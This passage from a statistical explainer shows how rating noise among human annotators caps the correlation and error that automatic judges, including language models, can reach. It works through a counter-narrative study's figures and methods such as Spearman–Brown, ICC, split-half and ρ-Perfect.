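| Toxicity | 3.58 ± 1.20 | 4.64 ± 0.47 | 4.86 ± 0.36 | 4.36 ± 0.96 |
| Fluency | 3.81 ± 1.02 | 4.77 ± 0.29 | 4.34 ± 0.75 | 4.31 ± 0.85 |

The ± figures that Jones and colleagues report are between-item SDs, which measure how much the panel's mean score varies from one reply to another. Jones and colleagues don't state this, but an analysis of their tables shows it. They give no formula, and they describe the figures as the standard deviation of the workers' annotation, which sounds like disagreement between workers.

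The 0.35 in ChatGPT's opposition score, 4.78 ± 0.35, is too small to be the SD of all the individual ratings pooled. The workers gave whole stars, and whole-star ratings with a mean of 4.78 vary least when 78% of them are 5s and 22% are 4s. Their SD is then √(0.78 × 0.22), or about 0.41. The 0.35 could be an SD of panel means, which can fall between whole stars, at 4.67 for example. The 0.29 reported for ChatGPT's fluency score is also too small for pooled ratings, whose SD would be at least 0.42.

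The last column shows that the ± is not a within-item SD. If it measured how far apart the workers were on a typical reply, the figure for all 180 replies would be some kind of average of the figures for the three generators. But for specificity, the generators have 0.76, 0.72 and 0.86 and the combined figure is 1.3, and an average can't be larger than all the numbers that go into it.

A spread between replies can grow this way, because combining the generators adds the differences between their means. With equal numbers of replies, the combined variance is the average variance within generators plus the variance between the generators' means. For opposition:

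average variance within generators = (1.33² + 0.35² + 0.60²) / 3 ≈ 0.75

variance between generator means = [(2.76 − 3.99)² + (4.78 − 3.99)² + (4.44 − 3.99)²] / 3 ≈ 0.78

combined SD = √(0.75 + 0.78) ≈ 1.24

This matches the published figure. The same calculation reproduces the combined figures for the other four aspects to within 0.01, as close as the rounding allows. Pooled ratings would also pass this test, so only the whole-star minimum rules them out.

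The ± values cannot be standard errors. With 60 replies per generator, DialoGPT's ± 1.33 for opposition would imply an SD of 1.33 × √60, or about 10 stars, but the highest and lowest possible ratings are only four stars apart.

The between-item reading also fits Jones and colleagues' remark that the correlations between automatic judges and workers are uninformative for ChatGPT's replies, because the workers' scores for those replies vary so little.

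About half of the variance in opposition therefore comes from differences between the generators, mainly between DialoGPT and the other two. The share is 64% for specificity but only 22% for fluency, because DialoGPT's grammar was much better than its arguments. If the researchers had left DialoGPT out, the standard deviation for opposition would have fallen from 1.24 to about 0.5 without any worker changing a rating.

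### Where the workers disagreed

For each aspect, Jones and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, which does account for the workers' disagreement. The last column of this table is an estimate from the two published figures.

| Aspect | Published ± | Krippendorff's alpha | Estimated within-item SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 1.3 | 0.599 | 0.96 |
| Opposition | 1.24 | 0.675 | 0.80 |
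| Relatedness | 1.02 | 0.599 | 0.75 |
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.534 | 0.79 |
| Fluency | 0.85 | 0.352 | 0.91 |

By alpha, the workers agreed least about fluency. Fluency also has the smallest ±, so reading the ± as disagreement would wrongly suggest that they agreed most about it. Of the ten possible pairs of the five aspects, ranking by ± puts eight in the wrong order of agreement and only one, specificity and opposition, in the right order. The remaining pair, specificity and relatedness, is tied on alpha.

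Alpha compares the disagreement about a text with the spread of all the ratings, so when workers disagree by a fixed amount, alpha rises as the texts differ more. Greater differences between texts also raise the between-item SD, so the two figures tend to rise together. A reader who mistakes the ± for disagreement would expect one to fall as the other rises.

This relationship makes it possible to estimate the within-item SD. When alpha uses squared differences and every text has the same number of ratings, it equals 1 minus the average within-item variance divided by the pooled variance. In the invented example, that gives 1 − 0.25/2.91 = 0.91 for opposition and 1 − 0.75/1.09 = 0.31 for fluency. Jones and colleagues don't publish the pooled variance, but with three ratings per reply it is about B + ⅔W, where B is the between-item variance and W the within-item variance. Solving for W gives:

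W = (1 − α)B / [1 − ⅔(1 − α)]

For opposition, the variance of the mean scores (B) is 1.24², or 1.54. The within-item variance (W) is therefore 0.325 × 1.54 / 0.783 ≈ 0.64, which gives a within-item SD of about 0.80. The estimates assume three ratings for every reply and an alpha based on squared differences.

The workers' ratings were somewhat further apart on fluency (0.91 stars) than on opposition (0.80 stars), although the published ± for fluency is a third smaller. This gap in stars is modest compared with the gap between the alphas. Fluency's alpha is low largely because most replies were fairly fluent, so ordinary disagreement could easily hide the differences between them. The workers were probably at least as far apart on specificity as on fluency, but alpha reached 0.599 for specificity because the replies ranged from vague to detailed.

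Ratings of spoken English show the same pattern. In *OpenEnded*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three annotators score 1,000 recordings of Mandarin speakers practicing English. Fluency had the largest standard deviation (2.98 ± 0.76) and the highest alpha (0.732). Prosody, which covers rhythm and intonation, averaged 3.49 ± 0.62 with an alpha of 0.637, and accuracy averaged 3.28 ± 0.62 with an alpha of 0.621. Chen and colleagues interpret the larger standard deviation as a difference between speakers, who had to think of an answer while talking. They suggest annotators agreed more on fluency because long pauses and filler words are easy to hear.

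If the ± figures are between-item SDs, the formula gives estimated within-item SDs of 0.43 for fluency, 0.43 for prosody and 0.44 for accuracy. The annotators would then have disagreed by about the same amount on all three, and the greater variety among speakers would be enough on its own to explain the higher alpha for fluency. This assumes that the alphas and the ± figures describe the same set of scores, which is uncertain because the annotators discussed and revised their scores for any recording on which they differed by two points or more.

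Alpha can even be very low when raters disagree very little. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), crowd workers' ratings of replies to toxic messages had low alphas, but pairs of workers agreed moderately often, because many of the ratings fell in a narrow range slightly above the middle of the scale. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026) reports an extreme case from replies in English, Spanish and Italian. Alpha for correctness was negative in several comparisons among human annotators and automatic judges, although they gave the same score to 62% to 97% of the replies. Nearly all the replies had the same score, so the agreement expected by chance was almost perfect, and a few differences were enough to push alpha below zero.

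The human annotators agreed on the safety score for only 46.3% of the English replies, and the researchers treated those ratings as unreliable.

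## How rating noise caps the correlation a judge can reach

Even a perfect judge, which gives every text its true score, wouldn't match the panel means exactly, because the means contain some error. The size of this error relative to the real differences between the texts sets the ceiling, which is the highest correlation a judge can expect to reach.

### Deriving the ceiling

The derivation treats severity, reaction and momentary error as a single error, e, with variance σe². Severity drops out if the same people rate every item. The true scores have variance σT², and K people rate each item.

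1. Each panel mean is the item's true score plus the average of K errors: Ȳ = T + ē.
2. Averaging K independent errors divides their variance by K, so ē has a variance of σe²/K.
3. The errors are unrelated to the true scores, so the variances add up. The panel means have a variance of σT² + σe²/K.
4. Covariance measures how two lists of numbers vary together, and a list's covariance with itself is its variance. The errors contribute nothing to it, so the covariance between the true scores and the panel means is σT².
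5. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

r(T, Ȳ) = σT² / √[σT² · (σT² + σe²/K)] = √[σT² / (σT² + σe²/K)] = √ρK

The fraction under the last root is the panel reliability, ρK. It is the share of the variance in panel means that comes from real differences between texts. In the earlier example of rating errors, the error variance was 1 for a single rating and 0.20 for the mean of five ratings. If the true scores also have a variance of 1, the panel reliability is 1/1.20, or 0.83, and the ceiling is √0.83, or 0.91.

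No other judge can expect to do better. A judge that hasn't seen the ratings can't predict the raters' errors, so its scores, J, can follow the panel means only by following the true scores:

r(J, Ȳ) = r(J, T) · √ρK

The judge's correlation with the true scores is at most 1, so the product is at most √ρK. In the example, a judge that correlates at 0.80 with the true scores should correlate at about 0.73 with the panel means.

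The highest correlation a judge can be expected to reach is the square root of the reliability ρK, but it is easy to forget to take the root. ρK is the expected correlation between the means of two separate panels, both of which contain noise. A perfect judge has no noise, so it would correlate more strongly with a panel's mean than a second panel would. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of computer representations of meaning, applies the root correctly. Its eight-person averages had reliabilities of 0.72 to 0.84, which correspond to ceilings of 0.85 to 0.92. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) instead treats the reliability itself as the upper bound for a noise-free model. With a reliability of 0.75, a judge that scored 0.80 would appear to exceed that bound, although a perfect judge would reach 0.87.

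### The matching floor on error

Noise also limits how close a judge's scores can come to the panel means. A perfect judge misses each panel mean by exactly ē, so its mean squared error is the variance of ē:

lowest expected mean squared error = σe²/K

Any other judge has this error plus its mean squared distance from the true scores. In the example the floor is 0.20, so a typical miss is √0.20, or about 0.45 rating points. Unlike the ceiling, the floor doesn't depend on how much the texts differ.

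In *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, Pieper and Voran (2026) derived both limits for tests in which people rate the quality of speech, images or video. They calculated the limits for 18 tests that averaged between 3.5 and 28 ratings per file. The correlation ceilings ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, and a perfect estimator's typical error ranged from 0.12 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale.

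### What the derivation assumes

Pieper and Voran show that the formulas only require each text's expected rating to equal its true score. The ratings don't have to follow a bell curve, and people don't have to disagree equally about every text. On a 1-to-5 scale, people can't disagree equally about every text, because a text can have a true score of 5 only if everyone gives it a 5, while people can disagree widely about a text with a true score of 3. When the amount of disagreement varies, σe² is the average error variance across texts.

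The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If several workers consult the same chatbot, some of their errors don't cancel, and σe²/K understates the noise. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) warns that the real ceiling may be lower than the formula suggests when raters share a bias. The warning applies only to a bias that the wider population doesn't share, because a population-wide bias is part of the true score.

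The ceiling holds only if the judge's errors are also unrelated to the panel's. In *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation*, Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020) showed, for measurements in biology, how an error common to two variables distorts the correlation between them. A judge built on the chatbot that the workers consulted could therefore exceed the ceiling. So could a judge tested on the ratings it was trained on, because a model can learn the noise in its training data, as Pieper and Voran point out.

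The "true score" is well defined only if all the raters come from one population. Narayanan found that the experts and the crowd workers who rated the SummEval summaries both produced reliable averages, but the two panels disagreed. A judge could therefore have a high ceiling with each panel and still not reach both ceilings.

The derivation is for Pearson's coefficient, so a judge that ranks every text correctly will still fall short of the ceiling if it spaces its scores unevenly. Pieper and Voran leave rank correlations to future work. They also stress that the limits are expected values, which a good judge may beat by luck in one study but not consistently.

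### How the ceiling rises with more raters

The single-rater reliability, ρ1, is σT²/(σT² + σe²), so σe² equals σT²(1 − ρ1)/ρ1. Putting this into the expression for ρK gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

ρK = Kρ1 / [1 + (K − 1)ρ1]

The square root of ρK is the ceiling:

| Single-rater reliability, ρ1 | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
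|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

How close a given correlation is to the ceiling therefore depends on ρ1. With three raters per text, a correlation of 0.50 is about three quarters of the ceiling if ρ1 is 0.20, but about half of it if ρ1 is 0.70.

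The first few extra raters help most, especially when single ratings are unreliable. A reliability of 0.80 already puts the ceiling on correlation at 0.89, and *A standard for test reliability in group research* notes that raising reliability further has only a limited effect on correlations.

Large panels can make even very noisy ratings reliable. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters scored the fluency of people speaking a second language. The mean of all 80 ratings had a reliability of 0.979, which caps a judge's correlation with that mean at 0.99. Working backward with the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of only 0.37 for one rater. The measured correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.39, so the formula fits these ratings well.

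A high ceiling can also rule out rating noise as the reason a judge disagrees with the raters. The nine raters in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) agreed so closely that their average had a reliability of 0.996, which puts the ceiling at 0.998. Almost none of the disagreement between their average and the two language-model judges tested could have come from the raters' noise.

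Noise alone is unlikely to explain a very low correlation, even when the raters' reliability is unknown. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, a judge's scores for invented acronyms correlated 0.156 with the average of three people's ratings. A perfect judge would have a correlation that low only if the panel reliability were 0.156², or about 0.024, which means noise would make up nearly 98% of the variance in the three-person averages.

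### A test with simulated ratings

Nobody can observe true scores, so the formula is hard to test on real ratings. Uto tested it on simulated ratings instead. He drew true scores for 1,000 essays on a scale from 0 to 10, then created two raters' scores by adding independent random errors, rounding to whole numbers and changing scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 10 to 10. The judge's target was the rounded average of the two raters' scores.

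Uto estimated the ceiling from the two raters' scores alone and compared it with the correlation a perfect judge achieved. The table shows averages over 100 repetitions at each noise level. The last column gives the agreement between the two raters as quadratic weighted kappa, which is common in essay scoring and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

| SD of each rater's errors | Perfect judge's actual correlation | Estimated ceiling | Agreement between the two raters |
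|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.985 |
| 0.50 | 0.987 | 0.991 | 0.965 |
| 1.00 | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.895 |
| 2.00 | 0.897 | 0.901 | 0.683 |
| 3.00 | 0.802 | 0.806 | 0.482 |

On average, the estimate was off by no more than 0.005. It was always slightly too high, probably because rounding adds error that the formula ignores. The same estimate came within 0.011 of the perfect judge's quadratic weighted kappa. At the highest noise level, the two raters' agreement fell to 0.48 while a perfect judge could still reach 0.80, so agreement between humans can be far below the ceiling.

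The simulated raters made independent errors and came from one population, as the derivation assumes. The test therefore shows that the algebra is correct and that rounding and a limited scale have little effect on the result, but real crowd workers may not meet these assumptions.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling estimates how well the judge correlates with the true scores. Spearman published a general version of this correction in 1904, for two measurements that both contain error. For an automatic judge, it is:

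corrected r = observed r / √(ρJ · ρK)

Here ρJ is the reliability of the judge's scores, the share of their variance that stays the same when it rescores the same texts. A metric that counts shared words always gives the same text the same score, so its ρJ is 1. A language model may give a different score on each run.

Suppose a judge's correlation with the panel means is 0.60, the panel's reliability is 0.75 and the judge's own reliability is 0.90. Correcting only for the panel's noise gives 0.60/√0.75, or 0.69, which estimates the correlation between one run of the judge and the true scores. Correcting for the judge's noise too gives 0.73, which estimates the correlation if the judge's scores were averaged over very many runs. A team that plans to run the judge once per text should use 0.69, because its scores will include the judge's noise.

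Repeated runs can't remove errors that the model makes every time. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), averaging several runs of a GPT-5 judge improved its correlation with people's average ratings only modestly, while averaging more people helped substantially. The formula predicts a modest gain from repeated runs when the judge is fairly consistent. If ρJ is 0.90, even unlimited runs can raise the correlation by only about 5%.

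*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applies the correction to automatic estimates of how safe places in images look to people. Each image had 7.4 human ratings on average, and the reliability of the mean ratings was 0.525. The ceiling is the square root of that reliability, about 0.72, though the paper gives 0.737. The observed correlation was 0.262, and dividing it by either ceiling gives about 0.36. Although the ratings were very noisy, the estimates would have been poor even with perfect ratings.

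A corrected correlation can exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. For example, an observed correlation of 0.70 and an estimated reliability of 0.45 give a corrected value of 1.04. Chance is a common cause. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) simulated noisy psychological tests whose true correlation was 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% of them were above 1. When reliability is low, the correction divides by a small and uncertain number, so an error in that number has a large effect on the result.

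A corrected correlation above 1 can also mean that the researchers underestimated the reliability of the ratings, for example by counting differences in rater severity as noise even though the same people rated every text. Or the judge and the panel may share errors, which breaks the correction's assumption that their errors are unrelated.

Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, advises reporting a corrected correlation above 1.0 as 1.0. That keeps the number within its possible range but hides a sign that something may be wrong. The correction doesn't improve the judge itself, and Schumacker passes on warnings from the psychologist Muchinsky that corrected correlations aren't directly comparable with uncorrected ones, aren't suited to significance tests and can't replace precise measurement.

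### The ceilings in the counter-narrative study

Jones and colleagues published enough statistics to estimate the ceilings for their replies to hate speech. The calculation assumes three ratings per reply, as inferred earlier, and uses Krippendorff's alpha as ρ1, because the two are nearly equal when there are many texts and alpha uses squared differences.

For fluency, alpha is 0.352, so the reliability of a three-worker mean is 3 × 0.352 / (1 + 2 × 0.352) = 0.62, and the ceiling on a judge's correlation is √0.62 = 0.79. The last two columns of this table are estimates from alpha and the published between-item SD.

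| Aspect | Alpha | Reliability of the panel mean | Ceiling | Within-item SD | SD of true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition | 0.675 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| Relatedness | 0.599 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 0.599 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.18 |
| Toxicity | 0.534 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Fluency | 0.352 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Overall score | 0.662 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 1.16 |

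Fluency's ceiling, like its alpha, is low mainly because the replies differ so little in fluency. If the workers had disagreed about fluency only as much as about opposition, the ceiling would have risen from 0.79 to just 0.82. If their disagreement had stayed the same but the replies had varied as much in fluency as in opposition, the ceiling would have been 0.91.

Pieper and Voran offer a rough cross-check that doesn't use alpha. Their model treats a five-point rating as 1 plus the number of heads in four tosses of a biased coin, whose bias depends on the text's true score. The model needs only the mean, the between-item SD and the number of raters. For the overall score it gives a ceiling of 0.93, almost the same as the estimate from alpha. Fluency again has the lowest ceiling, but it is 0.90 rather than 0.79, because the model predicts a within-item SD of only 0.65.

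The estimate from alpha is probably better because alpha is calculated from the workers' actual ratings. The model overstated disagreement in 17 of Pieper and Voran's 18 tests, so the workers disagreed about fluency more than is usual for texts with such high scores.

Vicuna, one of the three systems that had written the replies, was the judge that best matched the workers' overall score. It scored each of the five aspects separately, and the average of those scores had a correlation of 0.815 with the workers' overall score, about 88% of the ceiling of 0.92. With 180 replies, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from roughly 0.76 to 0.86, or 82% to 93% of the ceiling, even if the ceiling is exact.

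OpenAI's GPT-4, asked for a single overall score, reached a correlation of 0.783, about 85% of the ceiling, and ChatGPT reached 0.654, about 71%. Rating noise can't explain the correlation of −0.09 for ROUGE-L, a word-overlap metric. Vicuna's correlation with the average of the workers' five aspect scores was slightly higher, at 0.824, but Jones and colleagues give no alpha for that average, so its ceiling is unknown.

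### Comparing errors with the floor

Jones and colleagues report mean absolute errors, the average distance in stars between a judge's score and the panel mean, but not how well the judges correlated with workers on each aspect. The error floor is a squared error, so it has to be converted to an absolute error before the two can be compared. If the panel means' errors follow a bell curve, their average size is about 0.8 times the square root of σe²/K. For fluency, this is 0.8 × 0.91/√3, or about 0.42 stars.

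| Aspect | Approximate floor, in stars | Lowest error of any judge | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition | 0.37 | 0.58 | GPT-4 |
| Relatedness | 0.35 | 0.67 | GPT-4 |
| Specificity | 0.44 | 0.81 | GPT-4 |
| Toxicity | 0.36 | 0.52 | Vicuna |
| Fluency | 0.42 | 0.61 | Vicuna |
| Overall score | 0.38 | 0.65 | GPT-4 |

The judges gave whole stars, so rounding alone would have kept even an excellent judge's error slightly above the floor. Still, every judge could have improved, and the best one could have improved most on specificity. Under the same bell-curve assumption, rating noise accounts for nearly half of the best judge's squared error on fluency but only about 30% on specificity.

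Some errors were clearly the judge's own. GPT-4 gave DialoGPT's replies an average of 2.88 stars for fluency, while the workers gave them 3.81. Rating noise mostly cancels out over 60 replies, so it can't explain a gap of almost a full star.

A judge can also have a small error without being able to tell texts apart. GPT-4 gave all 60 of ChatGPT's replies five stars for fluency, so its scores didn't distinguish between them. Yet its error was only 0.23 stars, because the workers' average was 4.77. That error is well below the floor of 0.42, but the floor is an average over all 180 replies, and workers disagree less about texts they rate near the top of the scale.

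### The limit for votes between two texts

Some studies ask people which of two texts is better instead of asking for star ratings. Researchers then usually report a judge's accuracy, the share of pairs on which it picks the same text as a person did. Disagreement limits accuracy too. If 70% of people prefer text A to text B, a judge that picks A will match a randomly chosen person's vote 70% of the time, compared with 30% for a judge that picks B. The best possible judge always picks the more popular text, so its expected accuracy against single votes is the share of people who prefer that text, averaged over all pairs.

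This invented example has ten pairs and no tied votes. It shows the highest accuracy a judge can reach when the target is one person's vote, the majority vote of three people, or the majority vote of a very large group.

| Number of pairs | Share who prefer the more popular text | Against one vote | Against the majority of three | Against the majority of a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
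| 4 | 90% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 78% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All 10 | 72% | 72% | 77% | 85% |

Larger panels raise the limit, as they do for ratings, but not to 100% here, because people are evenly split on three of the ten pairs and the majority on those is random however many people vote. Two randomly chosen people would agree on only 65% of the pairs, so a judge with 70% accuracy against single votes would exceed human–human agreement and still be just below the 72% limit.

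Researchers have to estimate the majority share from the votes they collect, and small panels make it look too large. Among three voters, at least two always agree, so the observed share can't fall below two-thirds even when the population is evenly split.

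## Estimating the ceiling from real ratings

The ceiling depends on how much of the variance in panel means is error. Researchers can estimate that share from how much people's ratings of the same text differ. The right method depends on the data they have.

| Available data | How to estimate the ceiling |
|---|---|
| Every rating, with equal numbers per text | Split-half or intraclass correlation |
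| Two independent sets of ratings of the same texts | Agreement between the two sets of panel means |
| Every rating, or each text's mean, SD and number of ratings, with unequal numbers per text | ρ-Perfect |
| Only the panel means and the number of ratings | A model of how people vote |

### Correlating two halves of a panel

Suppose eight people have rated every text. The split-half method has four steps:

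1. Divide the raters at random into two groups of four and average each group's ratings of each text.
2. Correlate the two lists of averages. Suppose the result is 0.60.
3. This is the reliability of a four-person mean, so use the Spearman–Brown formula to double the panel: 2 × 0.60 / (1 + 0.60) = 0.75.
4. Take the square root, which gives a ceiling of 0.87.

Each random split gives a slightly different answer, so researchers average the results of many. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which studies how authentic images look to people, applies Fisher's z transformation to the correlations before averaging them, because their sampling distribution is skewed. It then converts the average back to a correlation and completes the last two steps.

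If the same eight people rated everything, each split should keep all of a person's ratings in the same half. Dividing each text's ratings separately would put a strict rater in one half for some texts and in the other half for the rest, so the rater's strictness would wrongly count as noise. When different workers rated different texts, researchers can divide the ratings text by text.

Three ratings can't be split evenly, and the doubling formula doesn't work when one rating is compared with the mean of two. Researchers can instead correlate pairs of single ratings and use the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the mean of three ratings.

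Very noisy ratings can produce negative split-half correlations, which don't give a meaningful ceiling. *Temporal dynamics of visual representations in the infant brain*, which used the method on brain recordings, set the ceiling to zero in such cases. Averaging the correlations before replacing a negative result with zero is safer. Replacing individual negative correlations raises the average, because the positive ones that arose by chance remain.

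### The intraclass correlation of an average

The ICC uses all the ratings at once, without random splits. If B is the variance of the panel means and W is the average variance of the ratings within a text, the basic version for a mean of K ratings is:

ICC(1,K) = 1 − W / (K · B)

In the table near the start, where three people rated texts A to E, B is 2.5 and W is 1.2. The ICC is therefore 1 − 1.2/7.5 = 0.84, and the ceiling is √0.84, or 0.92.

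This version counts differences in the raters' severity as noise, which is wrong if the same three people rated all five texts. The three raters' averages were 2.2, 3.0 and 3.8, and removing those differences reduces the error variance of a single rating from 1.2 to 0.7. The ICC rises to 0.91 and the ceiling to 0.95. This is the consistency version of the ICC in statistical software. The absolute-agreement version, ICC(2,K), still counts differences in severity as error and gives an ICC of 0.85.

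Researchers can calculate the basic ICC without the individual ratings if a paper gives each item's mean and SD. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) did this in *The Grounding Gap*, which compared language models with people on the meaning of words. They also had the individual responses for one experiment, so they could check this method. For abstract words, it gave a reliability of 0.941, compared with 0.924 from 1,000 random splits. For concrete words, the figures were 0.929 and 0.920.

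The formula has only one K, so unequal numbers of ratings are a problem. The items in *SCRIBE* had between 8 and 20 ratings, so the researchers randomly kept eight per item and repeated the calculation on 20 such samples. The split-half method gave the same ceilings to within 0.005. The researchers also compared their models with the eight-person means. A ceiling for eight raters would be too low for a model tested against averages of more ratings.

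### Repeating the whole study

The most direct way to measure how reliable an average rating is would be to collect a second average and compare the two. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) define the reliability of combined ratings as the agreement beyond chance between repeated studies that each combine k ratings per item.

Wong and Paritosh tested the idea on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity of meaning. They repeated the study twice on Mechanical Turk, collecting 13 ratings per pair each time. They then drew k ratings per pair from each new study, averaged them and calculated Krippendorff's alpha between the two sets of averages. Alpha was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13, which puts the ceiling for a 13-person panel at about 0.97.

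The cheaper methods gave nearly the same estimates. On the original data, the ICC was 0.590 for one rating and 0.950 for the mean of 13. Wong and Paritosh also applied the Spearman–Brown formula to two ratings per pair from one of the new studies, and the predictions stayed close to the measured reliability for means of up to 13 ratings. Two ratings per pair worked so well partly because there were 353 pairs.

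Repeating a study also works for majority votes and other combinations of ratings that have no ICC formula. When a second study is too expensive, Wong and Paritosh suggest simulating one with the bootstrap, which draws new ratings for each item, with replacement, from its existing ones. This gave 0.953 on the original WordSim data, close to the ICC. They caution that the bootstrap usually works better with 20 or more observations.

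With three ratings per text, it can be badly wrong. The simulated panels all draw on the same three people, so they share those people's errors, and drawing the same rating twice makes the ratings look more alike. On average, the resampled ratings vary only (K − 1)/K as much as the real ones, so the correlation between two simulated panels is about:

B / [B + (K − 1)W/K²]

For the fluency of the replies to hate speech, alpha implies a panel reliability of 0.62, but the bootstrap would give about 0.80. The ceiling would then appear to be 0.89 instead of 0.79.

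### Unequal noise and unequal numbers of ratings

Cumlin (2026), in *RHO-PERFECT*, offers an estimator for datasets in which some items have more ratings than others. Called ρ-Perfect, it calculates the error variance of each item's mean separately, then subtracts the average of these from the variance of the means:

ρ-Perfect = √[(B − average of sᵢ²/mᵢ) / B]

Here sᵢ² is the variance of item i's ratings, and mᵢ is the number of ratings. For example, suppose two more people rate text C, the most disputed text in the five-text table, and one gives it a 1 and the other a 5.

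| Text | Ratings | Mean | Variance of ratings | Error variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| C | 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 | 3 | 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| D | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| E | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column averages 0.29, and the variance of the means is still 2.5. The estimated variance of the true scores is therefore 2.5 − 0.29 = 2.21, and the ceiling is √(2.21/2.5), or 0.94, up from 0.92 before the extra ratings. The extra ratings made the mean for text C more precise, although people still disagree about the text as much as before.

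Five texts are enough to show the arithmetic but too few for a reliable result. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. Variance can't be calculated for an item with only one rating.

When every item has the same number of ratings, ρ-Perfect squared is exactly ICC(1,K), so the unequal disagreement that Cumlin presents as a weakness of the ICC is harmless. The new method makes a difference when the number of ratings varies between items.

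To test the reliability estimate, Cumlin needed datasets that people had rated twice. He knew of no public ones, although Wong and Paritosh had released their WordSim ratings, so he randomly split the raters of each of four datasets in half, ten times per dataset. For each split, he estimated the reliability from only one half and compared it with the test–retest correlation, which is the actual correlation between the two halves' average ratings.

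| Dataset | Items | Ratings per item | Test–retest correlation | ρ-Perfect squared | ICC(2,k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVCC (speech quality) | 4,974 | 8 | 0.801 | 0.796 | 0.822 |
| MovieLens (films) | 1,349 | 5 to 583 | 0.728 | 0.719 | 0.898 |
| SOMOS (speech quality) | 20,100 | 17 to 146 | 0.297 | 0.269 | 0.326 |
| MERP (emotion in music) | 60 | 6 to 100 | 0.502 | 0.483 | 0.554 |

ρ-Perfect squared was within 0.03 of the test–retest correlation on all four datasets, though always slightly low. The ICC was reasonably close on three but far too high on MovieLens, where it implies a ceiling of 0.95 instead of 0.85.

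Cumlin suspects that the uneven numbers of ratings caused the error. MovieLens films have 74 ratings on average, but some have very few. The average would also be 74 if half of the films had 5 ratings and half had 143. If people disagreed equally about every film, the average error variance of the means would then be nearly eight times what it would be with 74 ratings for every film, and almost all of it would come from the films with 5 ratings.

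### When a paper publishes only means

Many papers report panel means without any measure of how much people disagreed. Pieper and Voran fill the gap with their model of a five-point rating as 1 plus the number of heads in four tosses of a biased coin. For a text with a true score of Y, the coin lands heads with probability (Y − 1)/4. The variance of the ratings is then:

(Y − 1)(5 − Y) / 4

This spread is largest in the middle of the scale and falls to zero at both ends, as it must for real ratings. If ten people's ratings average 4.8, their total is two points short of the maximum of 50, so either two people gave a 4 or one gave a 3. If the ratings average 3, all ten people could have given a 3, or five could have given a 1 and five a 5.

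| True score | Variance in the coin model | Largest possible variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 4.8 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The model always predicts a quarter of the largest possible variance. Pieper and Voran cite earlier work that fitted the same curve to 28 sets of test results and found a median of 0.24. For six sets of image ratings, however, the median was 0.15.

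Nobody knows the true scores, so the calculation starts from the average of the panel means, M, and their variance, B. It also corrects for the noise in B:

W = K[(M − 1)(5 − M) − B] / (4K − 1)

VCC18, a speech dataset published without per-clip variances, has an average score of 2.92, a variance of 0.79 between clips and four ratings per clip. The formula gives W = 4 × (3.99 − 0.79)/15, or about 0.85. The error variance of a panel mean is a quarter of that, 0.21, so the ceiling is √[(0.79 − 0.21)/0.79], or about 0.85. Pieper and Voran's alternative is to use the average W from other tests on the same scale. In their data that average is 0.64, which gives VCC18 a ceiling of 0.89.

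They checked both shortcuts on 18 tests that had variances. The ceilings from the coin model were 0.006 too low on average and never off by more than 0.021. The borrowed value was 0.005 too high on average and off by at most 0.05.

Those results may be too encouraging for generated text, because Pieper and Voran used only tests whose scores covered the whole scale, and the average scores were all between 2.55 and 3.41. Modern systems often write text that nearly everyone rates 4 or 5. The replies to hate speech averaged 4.31 for fluency, and for those ratings the ceiling was 0.90 under the coin model but 0.79 when calculated from the workers' alpha.

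### Numbers that look like ceilings

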